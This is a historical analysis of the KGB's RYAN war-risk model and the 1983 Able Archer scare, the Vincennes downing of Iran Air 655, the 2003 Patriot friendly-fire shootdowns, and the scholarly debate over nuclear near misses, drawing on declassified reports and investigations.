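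## The KGB's computer model of war risk and the Able Archer exercise

The Soviet Union had satellites and radars to warn it of an American attack. In 1981, the KGB, its security and intelligence service, also began trying to detect an attack at the planning stage. It called the project RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad looked for signs of war preparations, and a computer model compared Soviet and American strength.

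RYAN was a decision-support tool meant to detect an intention to attack, so its errors were harder to expose than those of a missile warning system. If no attack came, the KGB could conclude that nobody had planned one, or that its enemies had only postponed it.

### A score for Soviet strength

The fullest account of the computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The U.S. government released the report in 2015 but censored many passages.

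According to PFIAB, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could not assess the strategic balance without such a model. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labor and currency reserves.

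The model gave the combined military, economic and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100. PFIAB does not give a formula, but a score of this kind would have the form:

Soviet score = 100 × (weighted Soviet total ÷ weighted American total)

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The level the model had calculated by 1984 |
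| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

On such a scale, the Soviet score could fall without any decline in Soviet power. A score of 60 would drop to 45 if American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, and to 40 if American power then grew by one-eighth. The score also depended on the weights. Giving electronics more weight than tanks, for example, would have lowered it.

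The model's score measured relative strength and contained no direct evidence of American intentions. KGB analysts assumed the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger, so they treated an unfavorable score as a warning of war.

A partly censored passage in PFIAB's report states that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. The deletions hide the basis for this claim. PFIAB found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans.

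The Politburo reportedly received the model's results once a month, but PFIAB concluded that their influence was "not clear". It suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Such trust would be automation bias, but the released text contains no example of a leader acting on a score.

### What officers had to count

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for war. The KGB then began drawing up lists of signs that its offices abroad should watch for. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published the instructions his office received in February 1983.

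*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes these instructions alongside records from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The London office had seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones. Officers were to find likely evacuation sites, check blood bank stocks, watch the places where officials made nuclear decisions, and keep track of the heads of churches and banks. In the United States, according to PFIAB, they also had to monitor movements of gold, expensive jewelry and rare paintings. Offices had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new.

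By November 1984, the KGB had a catalog of 292 indicators, divided into political, military, intelligence, civil defense and economic signs. Some concerned activity in the White House parking lot. The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 to varying degrees. The KGB had created 300 positions for the project and filled 50 of them with officers who watched the indicators around the clock. PFIAB also mentions 50 officers in a new section for processing RYAN reports.

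The East German records confirm the lists, the staff and the KGB's interest in using computers, but not the 40,000 elements or the score of 45. In his essay on the records, Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no sign that either service ranked the indicators, gave them numerical weights or decided how many would signal an attack. The computer plans also had problems, and Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, doubted that the Soviet Union would carry them out. Gordievsky independently reported a large Soviet model with numerical weights, but he said it was in the Ministry of Defense.

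These accounts are compatible if the comparison of national strength used weights and the checklist of warning signs did not. PFIAB writes that even trivial reports entered the database, but no released document shows how a report from London changed a number in the model.

An unweighted checklist of this length would have produced alarming results in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 292 signs appears by chance in one peaceful two-week period out of 20. Officers would then find about 15 signs per report on average, even with nobody preparing for war. To recognize an unusual number, headquarters would need to know how often each sign normally appeared. Even then, a single event, such as a large military exercise, could produce several signs at once.

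### How the search confirmed its premise

KGB headquarters assumed that the enemy was preparing an attack and asked its officers to find out how. A former officer recalled reading in an order that NATO was preparing for a "third world war". The KGB had no agent with access to an American decision to attack, so it relied on changes visible from outside. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would themselves prepare for war.

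The KGB and the Stasi had good agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed information about the alliance's crisis procedures. NATO had designed these procedures to give itself time to mount a defense. According to Fischer, the information did not reassure the two services, which declared that NATO could use the same procedures for an attack.

Many officers in the field had doubts. None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, but they still sent what headquarters wanted. In March 1984, the London office sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper. Headquarters praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially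 interesting.

The reports usually left out their sources and context, so headquarters could not easily tell secret information from a news item. Each one seemed to support the premise and led Moscow to ask for more. PFIAB called this "a self-reinforcing cycle", and Gordievsky called it a vicious circle. RYAN's reports came from many cities, but all were written in response to the same request, so their agreement was weak evidence.

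Both services recognized part of the danger. In August 1984, the KGB's Lev Shapkin told Wolf that they must not be deceived by faulty indicators. Wolf added that they needed to keep checking whether events amounted to a crisis.

How strongly the cycle affected Soviet leaders is less certain. The last KGB chairman, Vadim Bakatin, dismissed RYAN as a series of regular reports that nobody was about to drop nuclear bombs. The KGB's London station often failed to send its reports. PFIAB's clearest examples of the cycle date from 1984, after the Able Archer exercise that supposedly brought it to a peak.

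### NATO rehearses a nuclear war

Able Archer 83 began on 7 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. It was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the change from conventional to nuclear war by exchanging messages, without moving troops. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses a US Air Force report written soon after the exercise to correct the dates in some accounts, which have it starting on 2 November.

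*The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) includes a summary of the Able Archer scenario by NATO's military headquarters. In the scenario, a country called Orange, representing the Soviet bloc, invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacked along the whole front and used chemical weapons. NATO's side, called Blue, fired nuclear weapons at fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries. When this failed to stop the invasion, Blue's commander asked for a second nuclear strike, which was simulated on the last morning of the exercise.

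The exercise differed from earlier ones in several ways. Staff used new procedures and message formats for releasing nuclear weapons. Earlier exercises had begun with forces at general alert, but before this one, messages moved imaginary forces to that level step by step. Participants moved to an alternate headquarters and put on gas masks and chemical suits. They repeatedly referred to B-52 bomber flights as "strikes", and the Air Force report warned that this could imply a nuclear mission. PFIAB learned that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

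Able Archer was also the last part of a much larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge. In an earlier part, the Air Force flew about 16,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior officer of the Soviet General Staff, later said that he did not remember Able Archer but had considered the larger exercises the most dangerous.

Several of these activities, including the troop flights, protective suits and changes in communications, matched RYAN's indicators. The KGB also considered NATO's nuclear consultations a probable stage in preparing an attack, and NATO rehearsed them during Able Archer. But the full catalog of indicators dates from a year later, so its compilers may have drawn on what they had seen in 1983. According to NATO's summary, the exercise also involved less nuclear activity than in previous years because it began at a low level of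 crisis.

### The Soviet alert

PFIAB's chronology and NATO's summary show what each side was doing.

| Date | NATO exercise | Soviet actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Not yet started | Unusual military preparations begin |
| 4 November | Date of Orange's attack in the written scenario | Air units suspend flights until 10 November, except for intelligence flights |
| 7 November | Exercise begins; Blue's commander asks for guidance on nuclear weapons | Politburo member Grigory Romanov calls the international situation "white hot" |
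| 8 or 9 November | Blue's commander asks for a second nuclear strike late on 9 November | Moscow asks KGB offices about an increased alert at American bases |
| 11 November | Second strike and end of exercise | Alert apparently over |

The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Some aircraft had assigned targets and were ready to take off within 30 minutes at any time of day. About a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The board judged that at least some Soviet forces were preparing to preempt or counter a NATO attack.

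Soviet commanders expected the exercise between 3 and 11 November and began preparing before it started. They probably worried that it might conceal a real attack, which was how wars with NATO began in Soviet exercises. The popular story that they mistook the exercise messages for an attack in progress fits this timing less well.

American intelligence did not detect the large-scale mobilization it would have expected before a war. Some of the air activity may also have been routine. In October, Soviet air units in Poland had received orders to arm nuclear aircraft faster, within 25 minutes for one weapon and 40 for two, and they apparently practiced the new procedure that month. But routine practice does not easily explain why so many units suspended their flights during Able Archer and apparently ended their alert on its last day.

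### Perroots leaves the alert unchanged

American officers in Europe learned that Soviet air forces were at an unusual level of alert. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* identifies Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots as the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe at the time. He could have recommended a precautionary alert but did not, and American forces stayed as they were.

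PFIAB judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had warned them that Soviet leaders might fear a surprise attack. Perroots had more freedom than SAC's duty officer in June 1980, and the warning he received was partly true, because Soviet aircraft were on alert.

An American alert could have been dangerous because the KGB was looking for one. Gordievsky recalled that the telegram from Moscow wrongly reported an alert at American bases and gave the countdown to a first strike as one possible explanation. If Perroots had recommended an alert and his commanders had agreed, KGB officers could have truthfully confirmed the report. Each side would then have had real evidence that the other was preparing for war.

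Perroots's restraint was also risky, because American aircraft would have been less ready to survive if the Soviet Union had attacked. The peaceful outcome does not prove that he had enough information to rule out an attack, and he did not claim that he had. In a January 1989 memorandum, written as he retired, he asked what might have happened "if we had begun a precautionary generation of forces", meaning an increase in their readiness. He also suspected that Western intelligence was overconfident about its ability to detect a real Soviet alert.

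Two senior CIA officials replied that the episode was "worrisome" and that Perroots's concerns were partly legitimate. They accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences". Their reply carries some weight because the CIA had played down the scare in earlier reports.

### Records withdrawn from the official history

The State Department published Perroots's memorandum and the CIA's reply in February 2021, in a volume of its official foreign policy documents series. According to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, the volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022. It returned in January 2025 without 15 pages on Able Archer.

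The National Security Archive reported the removal in November 2025 and published copies of the pages. It said this was the first known case of the department removing declassified and published documents from the series. An official told the Washington Post that two courts had upheld withholding the information and that the department had no duty to announce the change.

The Archive's lawsuit had sought only the original of Perroots's memorandum. The district court let the CIA keep it secret because the agency had not been properly involved in publishing it. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024 but did not address whether the department should remove published pages. The Archive lost the case and so had an interest in the matter, but the department confirmed the removal. The department cited secrecy, and neither the removal nor the rulings cast doubt on what Perroots wrote. The official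 volume still contains a shorter note with a British summary of what was new in the exercise.

### Jones and Miles on the danger

Nate Jones, who studied the scare at the National Security Archive, argues that Able Archer increased the chance of nuclear war through miscalculation. He relies on American military reports, NATO's summary, Gordievsky's account and interviews with former officials. The journalist Fred Kaplan went further in *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), where he wrote that the newly released records showed the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

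PFIAB's findings support Jones, but they are not fully independent, since both use Gordievsky's information and Perroots's memorandum prompted PFIAB's inquiry. The evidence for the air alert is stronger because it includes intercepted Soviet communications. A Soviet General Staff article of February 1984, originally confidential, stated that NATO's exercises the previous year had been hard to tell apart from preparations for large-scale aggression. Soviet officers therefore expressed this concern among themselves as well as in public propaganda, though they could also have used such an article to argue for greater readiness.

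The historian Simon Miles rejects the idea that the exercise nearly led to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he used archives in the former Soviet bloc and concluded that Soviet-bloc officials had watched the exercise calmly. In his account, RYAN was "little more than a fledgling research and development project" in 1983. He defended this view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), after the State Department volume had appeared.

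The East German records support Miles's account of RYAN. In October 1983, the KGB had seven binders of possible indicators but no finished catalog, and it did not create its central RYAN division until July 1984. According to a Stasi report dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief said work on the problem continued but there were still no central decisions. Officers in London were already collecting reports, but the system for evaluating them was incomplete.

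Some evidence also indicates that Soviet leaders were less frightened than the KGB's cables suggest. Miles quotes Andropov telling the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". In May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Neither remark shows what leaders believed that November, when relations were worse and Andropov was gravely ill.

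Senior NATO participants told the alliance's historian in 2006 that they did not recall a scare. This is weak evidence for Miles's argument, because the participants may never have heard of the Soviet alert. Jones reports that the United States had removed references to the alert from intelligence it shared with its allies.

American analysts had at first taken a position close to Miles's. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 strongly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders saw a genuine danger of imminent conflict. PFIAB objected mainly to the analysts' certainty. It wanted them to estimate the probability of each explanation and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. For example, if there was a 20 percent chance that the Soviet fear was real, caution would be justified if wrongly dismissing it would do more than four times as much harm as wrongly believing it.

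Jones and PFIAB make the stronger case about the Soviet air forces, some of which took steps that could have led to a dangerous exchange of alerts. Miles is more convincing about the political leadership, since no released record shows the Politburo considering a first strike because of Able Archer. PFIAB admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge".

The model's part in the episode remains unproven. Historians have no RYAN report from November 1983, and the score of 45 is PFIAB's figure for 1984. Soviet commanders could have ordered the air alert because of long-standing doctrine and the dates of the exercise, without consulting a computer. The search for warning signs is more clearly connected to the exercise, because Moscow sent its officers an urgent request while it was under way. However, no available record shows that their answers changed what Soviet forces did.

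## Two cases in which the error was not caught: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot missile

The officers who handled the false missile warnings caught the errors in time, but crews in two air-defense cases did not. Comparing the cases helps show which habits and safeguards mattered. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

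### The Vincennes under attack

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (US Department of Defense, 1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report for US Central Command, explains why the ship's captain, Will Rogers, was expecting trouble. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark. Revised rules then stressed that captains could respond before being shot at. In late June 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Standing orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

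The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that could track many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. At 06:43 Greenwich time, the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on the boats. The Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. One of its guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, where Rogers and his crew were working.

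Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes after the shooting began. Investigators reconstructed its flight from the ship's data tapes. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance from ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | A crew member reports a possible F-14 |
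| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles | 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds later |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
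| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

### How the airliner became an F-14

Military ships identify aircraft partly by sending a coded radio signal, which a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. All aircraft can reply in a format called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. At about 06:50, the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added that label to the aircraft's symbol on the large display.

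The reply probably came from a different aircraft. The sailor's indicator picked up replies from one area at a time, and that area did not move with the selected aircraft. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still picking up replies from near the airfield as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Nobody has identified that aircraft, but the Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only Mode III replies from Flight 655.

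The crew also had evidence that the plane was an airliner. The identification supervisor checked the commercial schedule, which listed Flight 655, but the plane had left 27 minutes late. It was inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor but more than three miles from the center, and Rogers was used to seeing airliners keep to the middle. One officer stood up and told him it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark.

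Recent experience made it harder for the crew to accept that the aircraft was an airliner. At least 1,775 commercial flights a week passed through the airspace controlled from Oman. But of the 150 challenges American ships had issued to aircraft in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. A crew judging by these challenges would have thought airliners were much rarer than they were.

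### Reports of a descent

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed aircraft data to the senior officers, then began reporting that the airliner was descending, although it climbed throughout its flight. Three other crew members agreed that it was descending, but Fogarty's team could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

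The displays made this mistake harder to notice. The four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude in real time. To see the altitude, an officer had to select the aircraft and look at a small readout on his own console. The readout showed only the current altitude, so he had to remember an earlier reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

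Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's recollections differed so much from the tapes. Based on their advice, he suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they already expect. Once the coordinator was sure that he was tracking an F-14 on its way to attack, a descent made more sense to him than a climb. The explanation is plausible, but the specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and the same explanation would fit almost any mistake in the expected direction.

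Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the coordinator had confused range with altitude, or had called out only the range and others took it for altitude. The reported rate of descent supports this. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the coordinator described the aircraft as losing 1,000 feet per mile. A listener would get the same rate by mistaking ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles for altitudes of 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. The coordinator remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Both explanations could be true, because a sailor expecting an attack would be less likely to notice that he had read the wrong number.

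Several crew members also misremembered the aircraft's altitude as about 7,800 feet, and the ship's report that day gave the same figure. The supervisor of the ship's air controllers remembered seeing this figure when the aircraft was six miles away. Fogarty traced that reading to 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

#### The reused track number

Many accounts blame the confusion on a track number, the label that lets ships refer to the same aircraft over a data link. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, reported it as 4131, and Aegis correctly merged the two tracks under Sides's number. At about 06:51, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles to the southeast. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked for 4474 would have received the wrong aircraft's data.

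The records show that one fire-control operator selected the new track 4474, an aircraft flying at 448 knots, for five seconds. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but some of the crew remembered its speed as 445 or 450. The match might be a coincidence, and nothing shows that the operator passed the figure to anyone.

Fogarty concluded that a mix-up of tracks "did not occur" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. Someone may still have used the old number by mistake. The tapes cannot confirm this because they did not preserve what Rogers and his two main advisers had called up on their consoles. The reused number may have contributed, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the misplaced transponder reply.

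### The warnings and the view from Sides

The Vincennes repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio and received no answer, which Rogers took as a sign of hostility. Some of the warnings went out on a military distress frequency, although the task force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not respond there. Others went out on the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it, because he was busy with takeoff and had to talk to two air traffic control centers.

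Most of the warnings would have been hard for him to recognize anyway, because they addressed an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" and gave its course and speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing* reported that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, found only one warning specifically coded for the airliner. This was probably the last one, in which the Sides quoted a transponder code close to the airliner's own. ICAO also found that the flight had followed a normal commercial profile and that the Vincennes could not hear its conversations with air traffic controllers. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) states that the airline's crew was properly qualified and showed no sign of physical or psychological unfitness.

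Fogarty and ICAO agreed that the airliner had behaved normally. There is little reason to doubt this finding, since it came from the Navy's own tapes and embarrassed the Navy. Fogarty's judgment that Rogers had acted prudently is more open to question, because both men served in the same armed forces.

The crew of the Sides provides the best evidence that the aircraft could be identified. Two of its sailors recognized a regular passenger flight from the transponder code and altitude. The ship's captain judged the aircraft no threat because it was not flying toward his ship and emitted no military radar signals, and because F-14s had limited ability to attack ships. But the timeline shows no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes this. The Sides also had an easier task, since it was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was passing it instead of approaching.

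### Whether the false descent changed the outcome

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistakes had not been decisive. In his endorsement of the report, he pointed out that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". It had taken off from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was not answering. At 13,000 feet and nine miles away, it could still have attacked, and the false reports of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

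Crist gave the descent more weight and wrote that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". He criticized Captain Rogers's main adviser on air defense for passing on the report without looking at the readout in front of him. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew and trusted. Rogers, in turn, trusted the adviser. By the time Rogers heard the report, it had passed through two experienced men and probably sounded like a checked fact, although neither he nor the adviser had checked it.

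Rogers's conduct supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles and already believed that the aircraft was an F-14, yet he waited for confirmation because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. A correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given him a reason to keep waiting, although it was approaching the range at which he thought his defenses would become less effective. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

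Crowe told reporters that Rogers had never received "clear evidence" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. His argument suggests a problem with the orders themselves, which treated an approaching aircraft as a threat until something proved otherwise. That rule protected the ship against a surprise attack, but an airliner that could not hear the warnings had few ways to show that it was harmless.

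### Changes to displays and training

Fogarty's recommendations addressed several of these errors. He wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe proposed adding the word "ascending" or "descending" so officers would not have to compare numbers from memory. He also wanted a senior air-defense officer to confirm or correct important reports, particularly those arriving just before the captain had to decide.

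On the Vincennes, a displayed trend would have made a sailor less likely to confuse range with altitude, and a required check would have made the adviser look at his readout. But the check takes time, and it works only if the officer performing it has not already made up his mind.

Fogarty suggested missile exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, with civilian transponder codes, close to simulated enemies, so that crews would practice holding their fire as well as shooting. The Vincennes had prepared for suicide aircraft, small boats and missile attacks, and in one exercise it had to pick out attackers among normal air traffic. But in that exercise the crew relied mainly on Mode IV, an encrypted transponder format that friendly military aircraft use. An Iranian airliner could not answer in Mode IV, so the exercise had not prepared the crew to tell one from an attacker.

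Fogarty also asked the Navy to study the effects of stress on crews of highly automated ships, and Crist suggested measuring how people performed under peak workload in battle simulations. The Navy later studied this in a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that uses radar and computers to direct interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion, its main task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but it was not assigned to shoot down aircraft.

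The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a short summary of its classified report. In the two shootdowns, the system had misclassified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile. Patriot was there to engage both kinds of missile, so the errors made the aircraft targets.

The dead included Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. White was flying the F/A-18, and the other two men were the crew of the Tornado. In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile site.

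#### Trust in automatic operation

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and its operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The board thought such a design would be needed for heavy missile attacks, when too many targets arrive at once for people to examine each one. A crew that hesitates over a real missile may not have time to correct the mistake.

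Conditions in Iraq were very different. Over about 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. It also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake. That made nearly one in five of its eleven targets friendly, even though the error rate was only about one in 20,000 sorties. The same arithmetic applied to Petrov's alarm, because real attacks are so rare that even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false.

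The coalition had about 60 Patriot units, and several could observe the same aircraft, so there were more chances for error than flights. The board estimated that the number of possible observations was in the millions. It concluded that even very unlikely failures could lead to the loss of friendly aircraft.

According to SpaceNews, the board found that Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role in choosing targets. The board recommended more human oversight, but it described a complex chain of failures and said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong. The published summary is good evidence that training encouraged automation bias. However, it contains no minute-by-minute account of either shootdown, so it does not show how long the operators had to object or what they thought of the targets.

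#### Why a veto was not enough

An operator who doubted the software had few other ways to check it. Mode IV, which was meant to identify friendly aircraft, "performed very poorly". The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that it had never received enough support to be fixed.

Batteries also received little information from elsewhere, and the board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone". It found that Patriot, Navy Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft had no communication links or means of matching tracks with one another, although commanders tended to assume that they routinely shared information and agreed on which target was which. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

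Giving an operator a button to stop a launch would therefore have solved only part of the problem. If his screen showed a missile, the transponder check had failed and nobody else could tell him what was there, he would have had to reject the software's answer without any evidence that it was wrong. The board so recommended new displays, software and training, along with better identification and communications. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give an operator one clue that did not depend on a working transponder.

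More human control might make Patriot slower against a real attack. The board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But it thought operators would need more control in future wars, when Patriot might face missiles and aircraft at the same time. A fully automatic mode may be justified during a heavy missile attack, but the low number of missiles in Iraq made the case for human checks stronger.

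### What the missile-warning officers had that these crews lacked

The Vincennes crew had mostly correct data and misread it, while the Patriot system gave its operators an incorrect classification that they did not correct. Telling people to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but would have made the Patriot error worse. In both cases, people needed a quick way to check a particular piece of information.

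The missile-warning officers, who did better, were not also fighting a battle, and judging the warning was their main job. Time does not fully explain the difference. In June 1980, officers recognized the false display within two or three minutes, less time than Rogers had, while Petrov took about five minutes.

When NORAD's computers sent false missile counts in 1980, SAC could check them against sources that did not share the fault, by looking at its direct satellite feed and telephoning NORAD. The Vincennes had an accurate altitude on its consoles, but the officers relied on a voice circuit that carried the same mistaken report to all of them. The Patriot crews had even less to compare. Petrov could check little more than they could, but he knew Oko had faults and so had reason to doubt it, while the Patriot operators' training had taught them to trust the software.

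A prior belief can expose a false warning only when the warning conflicts with it. Petrov expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of five seemed wrong to him. The Vincennes crew expected an Iranian aircraft to join the fight with the gunboats, and a single approaching aircraft matched that expectation, which contributed to the error.

Waiting was also much more dangerous for the air-defense crews. The officers at NORAD in 1962 could wait to see whether a missile hit Tampa, and Petrov could wait for the radars. If Rogers had waited for proof of an attack, the proof might have been a missile hitting his ship. A Patriot crew facing an anti-radiation missile ran the same risk because the missile would be aimed at the crew's radar.

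A mistake also had consequences sooner. SAC's duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft and call them back half an hour later, and people far above him decided whether to launch missiles. Rogers already had permission to fire when the false reports of a descent began. His missiles hit the airliner less than a minute after the first of those reports.

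## How close the false alarms came to war

No false alarm on record led anyone to fire a nuclear weapon, but analysts disagree about why. Some credit the checks built into the warning systems, others a few individuals and good luck. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges "a great deal of debate" about what counts as a near miss.

Part of the dispute is about what "close" means. It can mean that few steps remained before a launch, or that those steps were likely to follow. The alarm of 3 June 1980 was close only in the first sense. American officers held the conference one level below the one that includes the president, but officers at every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong.

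### Individual judgment or working safeguards

The Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) examined 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. It concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Only four of the cases began with a missile warning system: the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, Petrov's alarm, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. The others include wars, a failed coup and a spy's false signal.

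The best support for this view comes from two decisions in 1983. Petrov rejected a warning that he thought his colleagues would have reported as real, and Perroots left American forces in Europe as they were, although another officer might have recommended an alert.

In a rare case, two officers received the same false warning and responded differently. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had agreed to warn of an imminent attack with two telephone calls, one minute apart, each consisting of three short breaths. In November 1962, Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, received the calls. He guessed correctly that Penkovsky had been arrested and did not inform London, although he was supposed to. Penkovsky's CIA handler received the same signal and reported it to his superiors, who ordered further checks. Reporting the signal caused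 no more danger of war than withholding it, so this case is weak evidence that disobedience was necessary.

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the report, has since developed the argument about luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he adds that political and military leaders have long acknowledged luck, while scholars have failed to account for it. It was luck of this kind that the faulty chip in June 1980 produced random errors, which made the false display easier to recognize.

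Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, takes the opposite view. *"On the Brink"—Really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reassessed the close calls since 1945, and he summarized his conclusion in a letter to the journal *Inference* as "the system has worked." He wrote that technical, procedural and human barriers had all functioned properly, and that luck did not necessarily explain the absence of nuclear war. He made a possible exception for the Cuban missile crisis. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin, 2020) likewise suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since that crisis.

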